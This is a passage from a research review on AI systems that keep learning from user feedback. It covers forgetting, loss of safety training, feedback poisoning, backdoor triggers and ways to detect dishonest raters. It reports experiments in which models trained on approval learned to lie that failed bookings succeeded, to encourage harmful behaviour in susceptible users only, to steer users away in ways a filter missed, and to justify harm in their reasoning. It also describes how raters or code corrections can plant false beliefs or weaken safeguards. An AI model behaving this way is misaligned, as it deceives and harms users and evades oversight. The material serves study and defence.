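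The measured loss also depended on which earlier model the final one was compared with. Researchers who study forgetting usually compare the final model with the model just after it learned each task. By that measure, PlanTF's driving score barely changed on average (−0.007), but its final score was 0.135 below the deployed checkpoint's. Most of the loss had already happened by the time the planner finished learning each group. Individual scenarios also changed more than the −0.007 average suggests, with 116 passes lost and 117 gained. Some of that is noise, since two runs that differed only in random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

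Li and colleagues simulated the stream of updates by dividing existing logs into groups, rather than collecting new data from a fleet of cars. The groups did not follow the order in which the drives took place, and the researchers had trained the deployed version of PlanTF themselves. With 56 scenarios, they could reliably detect only large changes in score, of about 0.14 to 0.17. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, however, every final version they tested scored below its deployed checkpoint, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851). Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss but produced no gain, so these planners may have had little to gain from the data or the training recipe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that updates can do hidden damage than that they cannot help. The researchers counted losses scenario by scenario, but eight scenarios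 per group are too few to judge any one type of driving.

### Negative flips that remain when forgetting is under control

A method can limit forgetting and still produce many negative flips. When forgetting is measured as the fall in accuracy on old data, it equals the rate of negative flips minus the rate of corrected errors, so the two rates can largely cancel out.

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured forgetting and negative flips separately. They trained a small neural network to tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones and updated it with each new three-month batch of apps. One of their datasets has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, 10% of them malware. After each update, they counted the malicious apps that the previous version had caught and the new one missed.

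Plain retraining on new apps lost 3.17% of the malware in this way at an average update. Two well-known methods for limiting forgetting, Synaptic Intelligence and A-GEM, did no better, at 3.40% and 3.46%. Replaying 200 stored apps lowered the rate to 2.76%. Harmless apps flipped at a rate of about 0.5% or less. Malware, the rarer class, flipped about seven times as often, and each of those flips meant that the system missed a threat it had previously detected. This is one of the few experiments that measure a rare case directly.

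Ghiani and colleagues then added a penalty on flips, which Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, had developed for image classifiers. For each training example, the operator runs both the old model $f_{\text{old}}$ and the model in training, $f$, and adds this term to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\,\big[\alpha + \beta\cdot \mathbb{1}(f_{\text{old}}\text{ was correct})\big]\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x)-f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2$$

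The squared distance measures how far the new model's output has moved from the old one's. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each kind of example, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty. In the malware study, $\alpha$ was 1 and $\beta$ was 0.5. Suppose the old model's scores for "harmless" and "malicious" were −1 and 2, and the new model's are 0 and 1. Half the squared distance is 1, so the penalty is $\lambda$ if the old model was wrong and rises to $1.5\lambda$ if it was right.

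With the penalty, flips fell from 3.40% to 1.19% under Synaptic Intelligence and from 3.46% to 1.76% under A-GEM. Under Synaptic Intelligence, recall, the share of all malware caught, fell by less than one point, and false alarms became rarer. Recall fell more on a larger dataset that covers 2014 to 2018. When the researchers tested each version on current and future apps from that dataset, adding the penalty to plain retraining cut malware flips from 2.09% to 0.76% but lowered recall from 70.8% to 61.9%. A model that stays close to its predecessor keeps more of what worked but adapts less to new threats.

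Language models also change which questions they get right while their average accuracy stays steady. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, trained successive versions of open models on the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 changed accuracy from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of all questions went from right to wrong, so 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right.

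Their remedy applies the idea of positive-congruent training word by word. It starts from the new model's task adapter and continues training it on the task's examples. When the adapter predicts the next piece of text correctly, training pulls its probabilities towards the new model's; otherwise, it pulls them towards the old model's. This cut negative flips by about 40%, to 6.1% of the questions. It also raised accuracy to 79.5%, so some of the reduction comes from the model making fewer mistakes.

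The method helped little when the new model was much better than the old one, because a weak old model has few correct answers to preserve. Between two versions of Microsoft's small Phi model, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%, and the method reduced flips by only 5%. These updates replaced the whole underlying model and did not involve learning from users, but the updates with small gains resemble the frequent, modest updates of a system that does learn from users.

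### Damage that depends on when the tests run

An operator who tests a system only at the end of each training round can miss a temporary collapse in performance during the round. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step. When training on a new task began, accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply and then partly recovered. They called this temporary collapse the stability gap.

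In one experiment, a network using replay learned 100 kinds of image in 20 stages. Its final accuracy averaged 32.9% across all stages. But its lowest accuracy on each earlier stage averaged only 0.5%, so at some point it had lost almost everything it had learned about each one. Testing every 1,000 steps instead of every step raised the measured figure to 3.6%, because the less frequent tests missed the lowest points. These temporary losses occurred with all the main kinds of method for limiting forgetting and were larger when successive tasks were less alike.

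De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that preserves performance on the old ones. When a new task begins, the network already fits its stored examples well, so replaying them produces almost no gradient. The weight updates therefore come almost entirely from the new task, and replay counteracts them only once performance on the old examples has dropped.

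For an operator who releases fixed versions, the gap matters only if a release falls within it, and testing old abilities before each release could catch that. The gap matters more when a system changes continuously, because people are using the system during the collapse. The experiments used small image networks and abrupt changes of task, so the drop may be much shallower in a large language model whose traffic shifts gradually.

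An update can also lead to damage that appears much later. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits one at a time. They placed a faint four-pixel square in the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3, then tested the networks on unmarked 3s.

Immediately after this training, the network recognised 92.9% of ordinary 3s, against 99.5% for a network that had never seen the mark. After both networks had learned the remaining six digits, the figures were 51.9% and 89.3%. Accuracy on other digits was not harmed. Replay reduced the effect, but accuracy on ordinary 3s still ended at 72.2%, compared with 90.2% without the mark. The same change did almost no harm when a network learned all the digits together.

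Guo and colleagues' explanation is that methods against forgetting protect the version of a class that dominated training. Here the marked 3s dominated, and ordinary 3s made up only 10% of the class. This is close to a direct test of rare cases, and the result is worrying for release gates because accuracy on ordinary 3s looked acceptable at first and collapsed only when later updates taught the system something else.

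### Safety training is easier to erase

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and they may add skills after safety training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether the order matters. They used a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and no safety training. They chose three capability tasks, made up of school science and common-sense questions, and three safety tasks: recognising toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when a user objects to an offensive remark. They trained the model on each pair of tasks in both orders, with the same number of examples for each task.

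In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more when it came first (17.9 percentage points on average) than the capability task did when it came first (3.8 points). In the most lopsided pair, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell 43 points after the model learned school science, while science accuracy fell only 1 point in the opposite order. Responding to objections lost far less than the other two, perhaps because it involves free conversation instead of choosing an answer.

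The losses were also uneven across demographic groups. After training on one set of common-sense questions, accuracy at recognising toxic statements fell by 38 points on average, but by 48 points for statements about Muslims. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell the most after each of the three capability tasks. An average can therefore hide a larger loss for one group. The researchers had given every group the same number of examples, so a group's share of this training data cannot explain the difference.

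Part of the explanation may lie in how sharply the safety loss rises around the weights that training reached. If $\Delta\theta$ is the change in weights during the second task, the first task's loss increases by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the first task's loss and $\rho(H)$ is its largest value in any direction. Two of the three safety tasks had much higher curvature than the capability tasks, so an equal movement of the weights could do more harm. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting, though six points are few for such a claim. The bound also shows why a gentler second round of training helps: halving the distance the weights move cuts the possible damage to a quarter.

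A third round of training on 5% of the original safety examples, a little over a hundred, restored almost all the accuracy lost on the safety tasks but slightly weakened the new skill. These tasks are much narrower than the safety training of a commercial assistant, so a commercial assistant's losses may differ in size. Still, the result supports testing safety separately after every update, including updates unrelated to safety.

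### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The safety experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers from another source. Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, preserves old abilities better. If so, systems that learn from reactions to their own outputs may lose less of their earlier ability than systems trained to imitate examples.

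In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and scores on the old benchmarks. At equal performance on the new task, reinforcement learning kept the old scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

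They found that forgetting could be predicted from how far the model's answers had moved on the new task alone, measured as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\Vert\, \pi)\big].$$

Here $x$ is an input from the new task, $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the models before and after training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. This quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test network and 71% in language models.

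The small network shows why reinforcement learning tends to change a model less. Its task was to classify a handwritten digit as odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. Supervised training taught it one arbitrary choice among these correct answers. Reinforcement learning could only strengthen correct answers that the network already gave at least occasionally, so the network ended up closer to where it started. When supervised training instead used the correct answers closest to the network's existing outputs, it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from staying close to the old model rather than from using rewards.

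Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights, using old tasks that included two tests of safety behaviour. They traced the benefit to training on the model's current outputs. Regenerating the training answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, but generating them only once, before training, was not enough. By this reasoning, a system that updates every few hours on its own recent answers should forget less than one that trains on conversations with a version replaced months ago.

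Later work has narrowed the claim that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that fine-tuning looked bad partly because researchers chose its settings to maximise the new skill. Smaller weight changes and smaller batches lowered the score on a tool-use task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on old abilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning this way matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss on others. This is a strong objection to comparisons based on one or two settings, but a weaker one to Shenfeld and colleagues' work, which compared the best trade-offs across dozens.

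The opposite objection is that reinforcement learning looked too good because the tests were easy. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that some earlier studies used datasets published years before the model, so the model may have already seen them in its original training. They trained image-and-text models on a series of recent, less familiar tasks, such as navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also caused serious forgetting.

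They also explain why a common safeguard fails. Many reinforcement-learning methods penalise divergence from the old model, but measure it on inputs from the new task. Luo and colleagues proved that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (short pieces of text), and $\bar{D}$ is the average divergence per token on inputs from the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 points requires an average divergence of 0.0002 or less. Divergence on new inputs is a good substitute only if new and old inputs are similar. Rare cases may differ most from the bulk of new data, so they are where this safeguard is likely to be weakest.

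Three further studies suggest that no single property of reinforcement learning determines whether a model keeps its earlier abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning disrupts fewer of a model's internal circuits than supervised training but teaches the new task more slowly. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models forgot little under reinforcement learning, but only when it was combined with a large pretrained model and small adapters. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model can lose the ability to solve some problems even within one run on a fixed set of problems, while the average score conceals the losses. As the model changes, so do the problems it can learn from, and the others receive no reinforcement.

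That last study tracks individual problems, but the others mostly report averages over old tasks, so they don't show whether a system would still work as well as before for a small minority of users. Shenfeld, Chen and their colleagues also rewarded answers for being correct, which avoids the problem that users' reactions can be misleading.

### Weight updates against examples in context

An operator could try to avoid forgetting by leaving the model's weights unchanged and putting past examples in its context. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with continual weight updates. Its system, continual learning as a service, records an agent's interactions, trains an adapter on them in the background, and loads the new weights while the agent keeps working.

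The agent, a model with 8 billion weights, had to obey a set of complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the agent improved. The agent faced 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. Forgetting here means the drop from the agent's best success rate on each earlier batch to its success rate on that batch at the end.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting (points) |
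|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – |
| Examples in context | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| Weight updates, REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| Weight updates, PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Weight updates, SDPO | 75.2% | 4.2 |

The three weight-update methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and SDPO also learns from feedback in words. SDPO forgot roughly half as much as the agent with examples in context, while the difference for REINFORCE++ was too small to mean much. The agent with examples in context ended slightly below the one that had learned nothing, so leaving the weights alone does not guarantee stable behaviour.

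However, all five batches came from one kind of task, and Fallah and colleagues did not test unrelated abilities, where damage from weight updates would be harder to undo. CLaaS therefore shows that weight updates can retain more of what an agent has learned on the job, but it does not show that they are safer for its other abilities.

### How well replay works, and what it leaves out

CLaaS also shows that old examples can become harmful. It uses replay mainly to learn more from each recorded interaction, which stays available for a limited number of updates. With REINFORCE++, success improved as that limit rose from 1 to 25, but training became unstable at 50 because the stored answers came from a version of the agent that no longer resembled the current one. Training with SDPO remained stable at 50.

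Small stores can do a lot to preserve old abilities, as the driving and safety experiments showed. In the malware study, with the penalty on flips in place, enlarging the store towards 1,000 apps cut flips by nearly half. But replay protects only what is in the store. Li and colleagues kept one group of driving scenarios out of all the updates and the store, and Diffusion Planner's average path error on that group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres despite replay. More than half of the rise came with the first update, before replay began, and some of it may be due to a change in how the researchers handled the weights.

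A store filled at random will also contain few rare cases. Among 200 random examples, a type of request that makes up 1% of traffic appears twice on average and is missing 13% of the time. A type that makes up 0.1% is missing 82% of the time. Privacy rules or deletion requests may remove some of the examples that get in. An operator could reserve space for particular groups, but would first have to recognise which requests belong to them.

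## Experiments: how user feedback can be manipulated, and how it misleads without an attacker

Users whose approval trains a system may be dishonest, or sincere but mistaken. Feedback poisoning means giving dishonest feedback to change what a system learns. It has often seemed a minor risk, because users can rate only what the model writes and many honest ratings should outweigh a few dishonest ones.

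### Teaching a model by rating its answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with only an ordinary user's ability to write prompts and rate the replies. In earlier attacks, the attacker could usually also write the replies or had some other access to the training process. Here the simulated attacker asked questions to which the model might give either a true or a false answer, then approved the false answers and rejected the true ones.

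This works because training on ratings shifts the probability that the model gives each possible answer. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. Training moves the log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

The rate is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The same push therefore changes the answers of an undecided model about 25 times as much as those of a model that is 99% sure. If the model never gives the false answer, the attacker cannot approve it.

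The damage spreads beyond the conversations that the attacker rated, because the same weights also produce the model's answers to related questions. The false answer therefore becomes more likely when someone else asks about the subject in different words.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 ratings. Of these, 200 were dishonest and the rest came from a public collection of preference data. Some of the false claims described invented animals as real. Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% to 65%, depending on how closely the attacker's conversations resembled the later questions. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release gate based on general ability would probably have passed the update.

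In a separate test with false financial news, 100 dishonest ratings led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time, even when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings. The starting point was higher in this test, as the model chose the false news 34% of the time without any dishonest ratings.

| False claim or habit | Dishonest ratings | Two-option questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
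| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65% | Model kept its earlier answers |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81% | Model kept its earlier answers |
| False facts, more ratings | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals, second training method | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The open-ended results matter more for a chatbot, because its users rarely give it two answers to choose from. In those tests, the model mostly did not adopt the false facts. Even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were dishonest, it reverted to what it had learned before. The false claims reached 16% of answers only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were dishonest, and few attackers could supply half of a product's feedback.

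Insecure code was much easier to teach than false facts. After 200 dishonest ratings, 60% of the model's programs skipped a standard check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely to do so, whereas a false fact had to replace something the model had already learned. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens answers a model already gives some of the time.

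The results for facts were weak because the attacker had limited access. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended replies.

The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of responses, the model chose the false claim in only 11% of two-option questions. That is far below the 51% with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. Some training methods may therefore resist this attack much better than others.

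The researchers did not attack a commercial system. They checked that GPT-5 would produce both kinds of answer when prompted, but never trained it. The experiment shows that ratings alone can change what a small open model says and does. Companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't see, so it is unclear how many dishonest ratings would reach a commercial assistant's training.

### When users can also edit the answers

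Code assistants can give an attacker more control because their users often correct suggestions as well as accept or reject them. A correction puts the user's own text into the data, which is closer to the direct access that produced the 93% figure. *FDI* (feedback data injection), by Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), had studied this route a year earlier and listed seven parts of a code assistant that can learn from users. These include the model, the filter that rejects unwanted requests, the filter that blocks insecure code and the program that ranks suggestions. An attacker could therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the model.

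The researchers attacked two systems they had rebuilt from published designs. One used GPT-3.5, stored users' corrections, and added the relevant ones to the context of new requests. Malicious corrections led it to suggest dangerous commands and harmful web links to other users, without any change to its weights. The other extended FauxPilot, an open-source assistant, with continual training on feedback. A small number of malicious samples led it to suggest vulnerable code, advertisements and malicious software libraries.

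The existing defences that Sun and colleagues tried were ineffective. They also point out that an attacker can test each new version, so frequent updates give the attacker more chances to refine an attack. Their results show that the designs are vulnerable, though a particular product may not be, since the company may have added protections that the rebuilt systems lacked.

### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

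Dilution fails in some of these experiments because most honest feedback concerns something else. Suppose that each dishonest rating raises the log-odds of a false answer by $d$, and that the average honest rating lowers them by $h$. After one pass through $N_d$ dishonest and $N_h$ honest ratings, the log-odds have changed by roughly

$$N_d\,d - N_h\,h.$$

If most honest ratings concern other subjects, $h$ is close to zero and adding more of them changes little. With 100 honest ratings for every dishonest one, the honest ratings would cancel the attack only if the average honest rating pushed back at least 1% as hard as a dishonest one pushed forward. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for their 73% result. By this reasoning, dilution protects popular subjects, because many honest users also rate answers about them, but does little for obscure ones.

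The largest test of whether poisoning depends on the number of malicious samples or their share of the data used training text instead of ratings. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They hid 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. Behaviour that appears only after a trigger like this is called a backdoor.

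The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. One hundred documents were not enough at any size.

The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

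The attackers in these experiments wrote whole documents or answers, and their triggers were absent from the clean data, so almost nothing in training counteracted them. In a smaller test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore give good reason to count bad examples as well as measure their share, but they don't show that 250 thumbs-up clicks could have the same effect. The share still matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that overall quality on clean text falls as the corrupted share of the training data rises.

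Clean data can make poisoning stronger. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on these lists alone still answered Michael's ordinary questions in English. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

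The proposed explanation is that the added lists provide a contrast. In the first 5,000 examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so training can link the hidden trait to the task rather than the name. The clean lists involve the same task without the trait, which makes the name the best predictor of the trait. An operator who checked a suspicious batch by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong. The effect may not occur in every stream of user feedback, because Clarke and colleagues used example answers rather than ratings, and the clean data had to closely resemble the poisoned data.

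The concern that users could poison a model through their contributions is old for this field. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that about 100 malicious examples could make models classify hostile texts containing a chosen name as positive. Filtering out the examples that the model fit least well removed many of the malicious ones, but also some good data.

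### Finding the dishonest raters

A single odd rating is weak evidence of bad faith, but a user who gives many is easier to recognise. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* to separate helpful users from trolls, who deliberately teach a chatbot badly. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, about ten per user. Half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the basic case.

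Their most effective method in that case has four steps.

1. It divides the data into parts and trains a model on all but one of them.
2. It uses that model to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until every label has a prediction.
3. It removes all the data from any user who disagrees with the predictions too often.
4. It removes individual labels that disagree with the predictions from the users who remain.

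The table gives the final classifier's error rate. In the "disguised abuse" column, trolls submit only abusive messages that are hard to recognise, and label them all safe.

| Treatment of the data | No trolls | Basic trolls | Disguised abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels only | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
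| Remove all troll data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against basic trolls, judging users as well as labels removed most of the avoidable error. But it also discarded a lot of good data, since only 54% of the examples it removed should have been removed. When there were no trolls, error rose slightly.

A gentler method gives each label a trust score that combines the label itself with the user's record:

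$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, $\bar{f}$ is the average of that probability over the user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a doubtful label with $f(x) = 0.6$ scores 0.75 if the user's average is 0.9 but only 0.4 if it is 0.2. This method had a slightly higher error against basic trolls, at 15%, but did no harm when all users were honest.

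Ju and colleagues also tried it on 527 messages that real users had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid workers judged which messages were poor responses. Considering a user's other messages identified the poor ones more accurately than judging each message alone. This supports the general approach, but it doesn't test whether the approach can detect dishonest ratings, because the users had not rated anything.

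None of the methods improved on ordinary training when trolls submitted only disguised abuse. The researchers think this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same kind. An attacker who praises false answers on an obscure subject may create the same problem, because a filter that learns from other people's ratings needs their ratings on that subject. Such a filter can also mistake an honest user with unusual needs for a troll.

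Companies that pay raters can check their work with questions whose answers the company already knows. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) develops a way to choose such questions for language-model training, where they are harder to find than for tasks such as labelling images. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that honest people may prefer different responses, so there is often no true label. Members of the public are even harder to check because they can ignore a test question.

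An operator can also look for signs of bias in the trained system. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) proposes checking whether a model's responses to a prompt fall into two distinct groups, and whether the reward model scores the biased group higher. In its test, 50 prompts produced a strong sign of this pattern in a deliberately biased model, compared with two in an ordinary one. But the method's false positive rate was 56%, too high to justify blocking a release on its result alone.

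Some systems can do part of their training without ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with rewards from fixed, checkable rules uses no outside preference labels, so dishonest ratings can't enter at that stage. This suits code with reliable tests or mathematics with known answers, but it doesn't help much with personal advice or tone, where no program can check whether an answer was good.

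### Honest ratings can still steer a system

Even if every rating is honest, the result depends on who rates which answer. Suppose Alice tends to judge health answers unsafe, Bob tends to judge political answers unsafe, and each has time to rate one answer. Both answers are likely to count as unsafe if Alice rates the health answer and Bob the political one, but safe if they swap. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026), the source of this example, studied how far someone could steer a model by choosing who rates which answers.

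The researchers used an existing collection of safety judgments on chatbot responses. In each simulated arrangement, 104 people judged three responses each, and every response received three judgments. The assigner could use people's past judgments to predict how they would react, but had to keep everyone's workload and the gender balance of each panel the same. A language model then learned from the selected judgments and classified new responses.

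In one split of the data, the share of responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% under a neutral assignment to 72% under a strategic one. In another split, it rose only from 0% to 5%, and in a larger design the estimated effect was small enough to be due to chance. With people's ratings of road hazards in videos, the researchers could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

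When a neutral rule made some of the rater assignments, the upward- and downward-steered models ended up closer together in the road test. Consumer products rarely assign raters this formally, but their operators do decide which users are asked for feedback and when. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that these choices could shape what a system learns even if nobody intends them to, although their experiments tested only deliberate steering.

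*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often have no stable preference about the complex, value-laden questions that matter most in training, and that their answers may not reflect a real preference. If so, removing dishonest raters would make the data cleaner, but the remaining honest ratings still wouldn't measure what developers want to measure.

### Learning to single out susceptible users

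A model can also learn to exploit people who rate it honestly. This is a kind of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer intended to reward. A mild form is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI reported it in an update to GPT-4o.

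In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval could produce worse behaviour. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models predicted how those users would rate it. The researchers then used the KTO method to train it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

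They built four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In booking requests, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- In requests for advice about a risky choice, the model learned to leave out the dangers.
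- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded them. That is plausible for the bookings, because users cannot see that the tool failed, but much less so for the therapy-like chats, where many people would value difficult advice. The researchers therefore repeated those chats with a mixture of users, only a minority of whom were susceptible.

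Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified them from descriptions of users in its context. Some descriptions implied that a user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model learned to target susceptible users even when the descriptions didn't directly reveal their susceptibility.

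A calculation shows why so few users can be enough. Suppose most users approve of good advice 90% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The susceptible 2% approve of good advice 50% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90%.

| Model's behaviour | Approval, other users | Approval, susceptible users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 90% | 50% | 89.2% |
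| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

Targeting raises the average by less than one point, but it gives the highest approval of the three. Training can produce targeting because the model can tell the groups apart, and the same ability lets a large model serve users with different needs. The honest majority doesn't prevent the targeting, and its ratings may even help the model learn where to confine the behaviour, much as clean examples did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments.

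In the table, approval rises most among the people the model harms, from 50% to 90%. Splitting the ratings by group reveals many cases of uneven improvement, but here it would make the result look like a success. To detect the harm, an operator would need a measure of users' interests that doesn't depend on their approval.

Targeting also requires some information about the person giving the rating. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages reveal much more, and stored memory can add details from earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues warn that personalisation through memory could lead to harmful behaviour that appears only with a particular kind of user.

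### Fixes that hid the problem or changed its form

The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety training to every round. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like chats. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer without behaving much better.

The experiments also used GPT-4o-mini to read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The versions tested included a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-like and political conversations, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

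In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The filter was less likely to flag this, and a user would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on users' approval. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the original model. A judge model could detect the most obvious harm when given conversations like those used in training, but outside testers would usually lack access to such conversations. The trained model's written reasoning was also unreliable for detecting harm, because it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

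Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour again increased substantially. They regard these results as a lower bound because they tuned the training settings less carefully for these models. Because the effect also appeared in these models, it is unlikely to be specific to one small model, but the new experiments used the same simulated users.

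The largest uncertainty is therefore how often real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers did not run a live trial because of its cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to harmful advice. They cite related evidence from Wen and colleagues (2024), who found in a study with human evaluators that training on ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right. Those evaluators judged answers to factual and coding questions, where the stakes were much lower than in a conversation about drug use.

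## Theory: protecting rare users and resisting manipulation pull apart

Suppose a service trains on one rated conversation from each of 10,000 users. One hundred of them (1%) speak an unusual dialect and want answers that the model rarely gives. Another hundred are dishonest raters who have agreed to praise the same false answers. The operator doesn't know who belongs to which group. Both groups disagree with the other 9,800 users, so the model fits both badly, and each appears as a small cluster of high losses.

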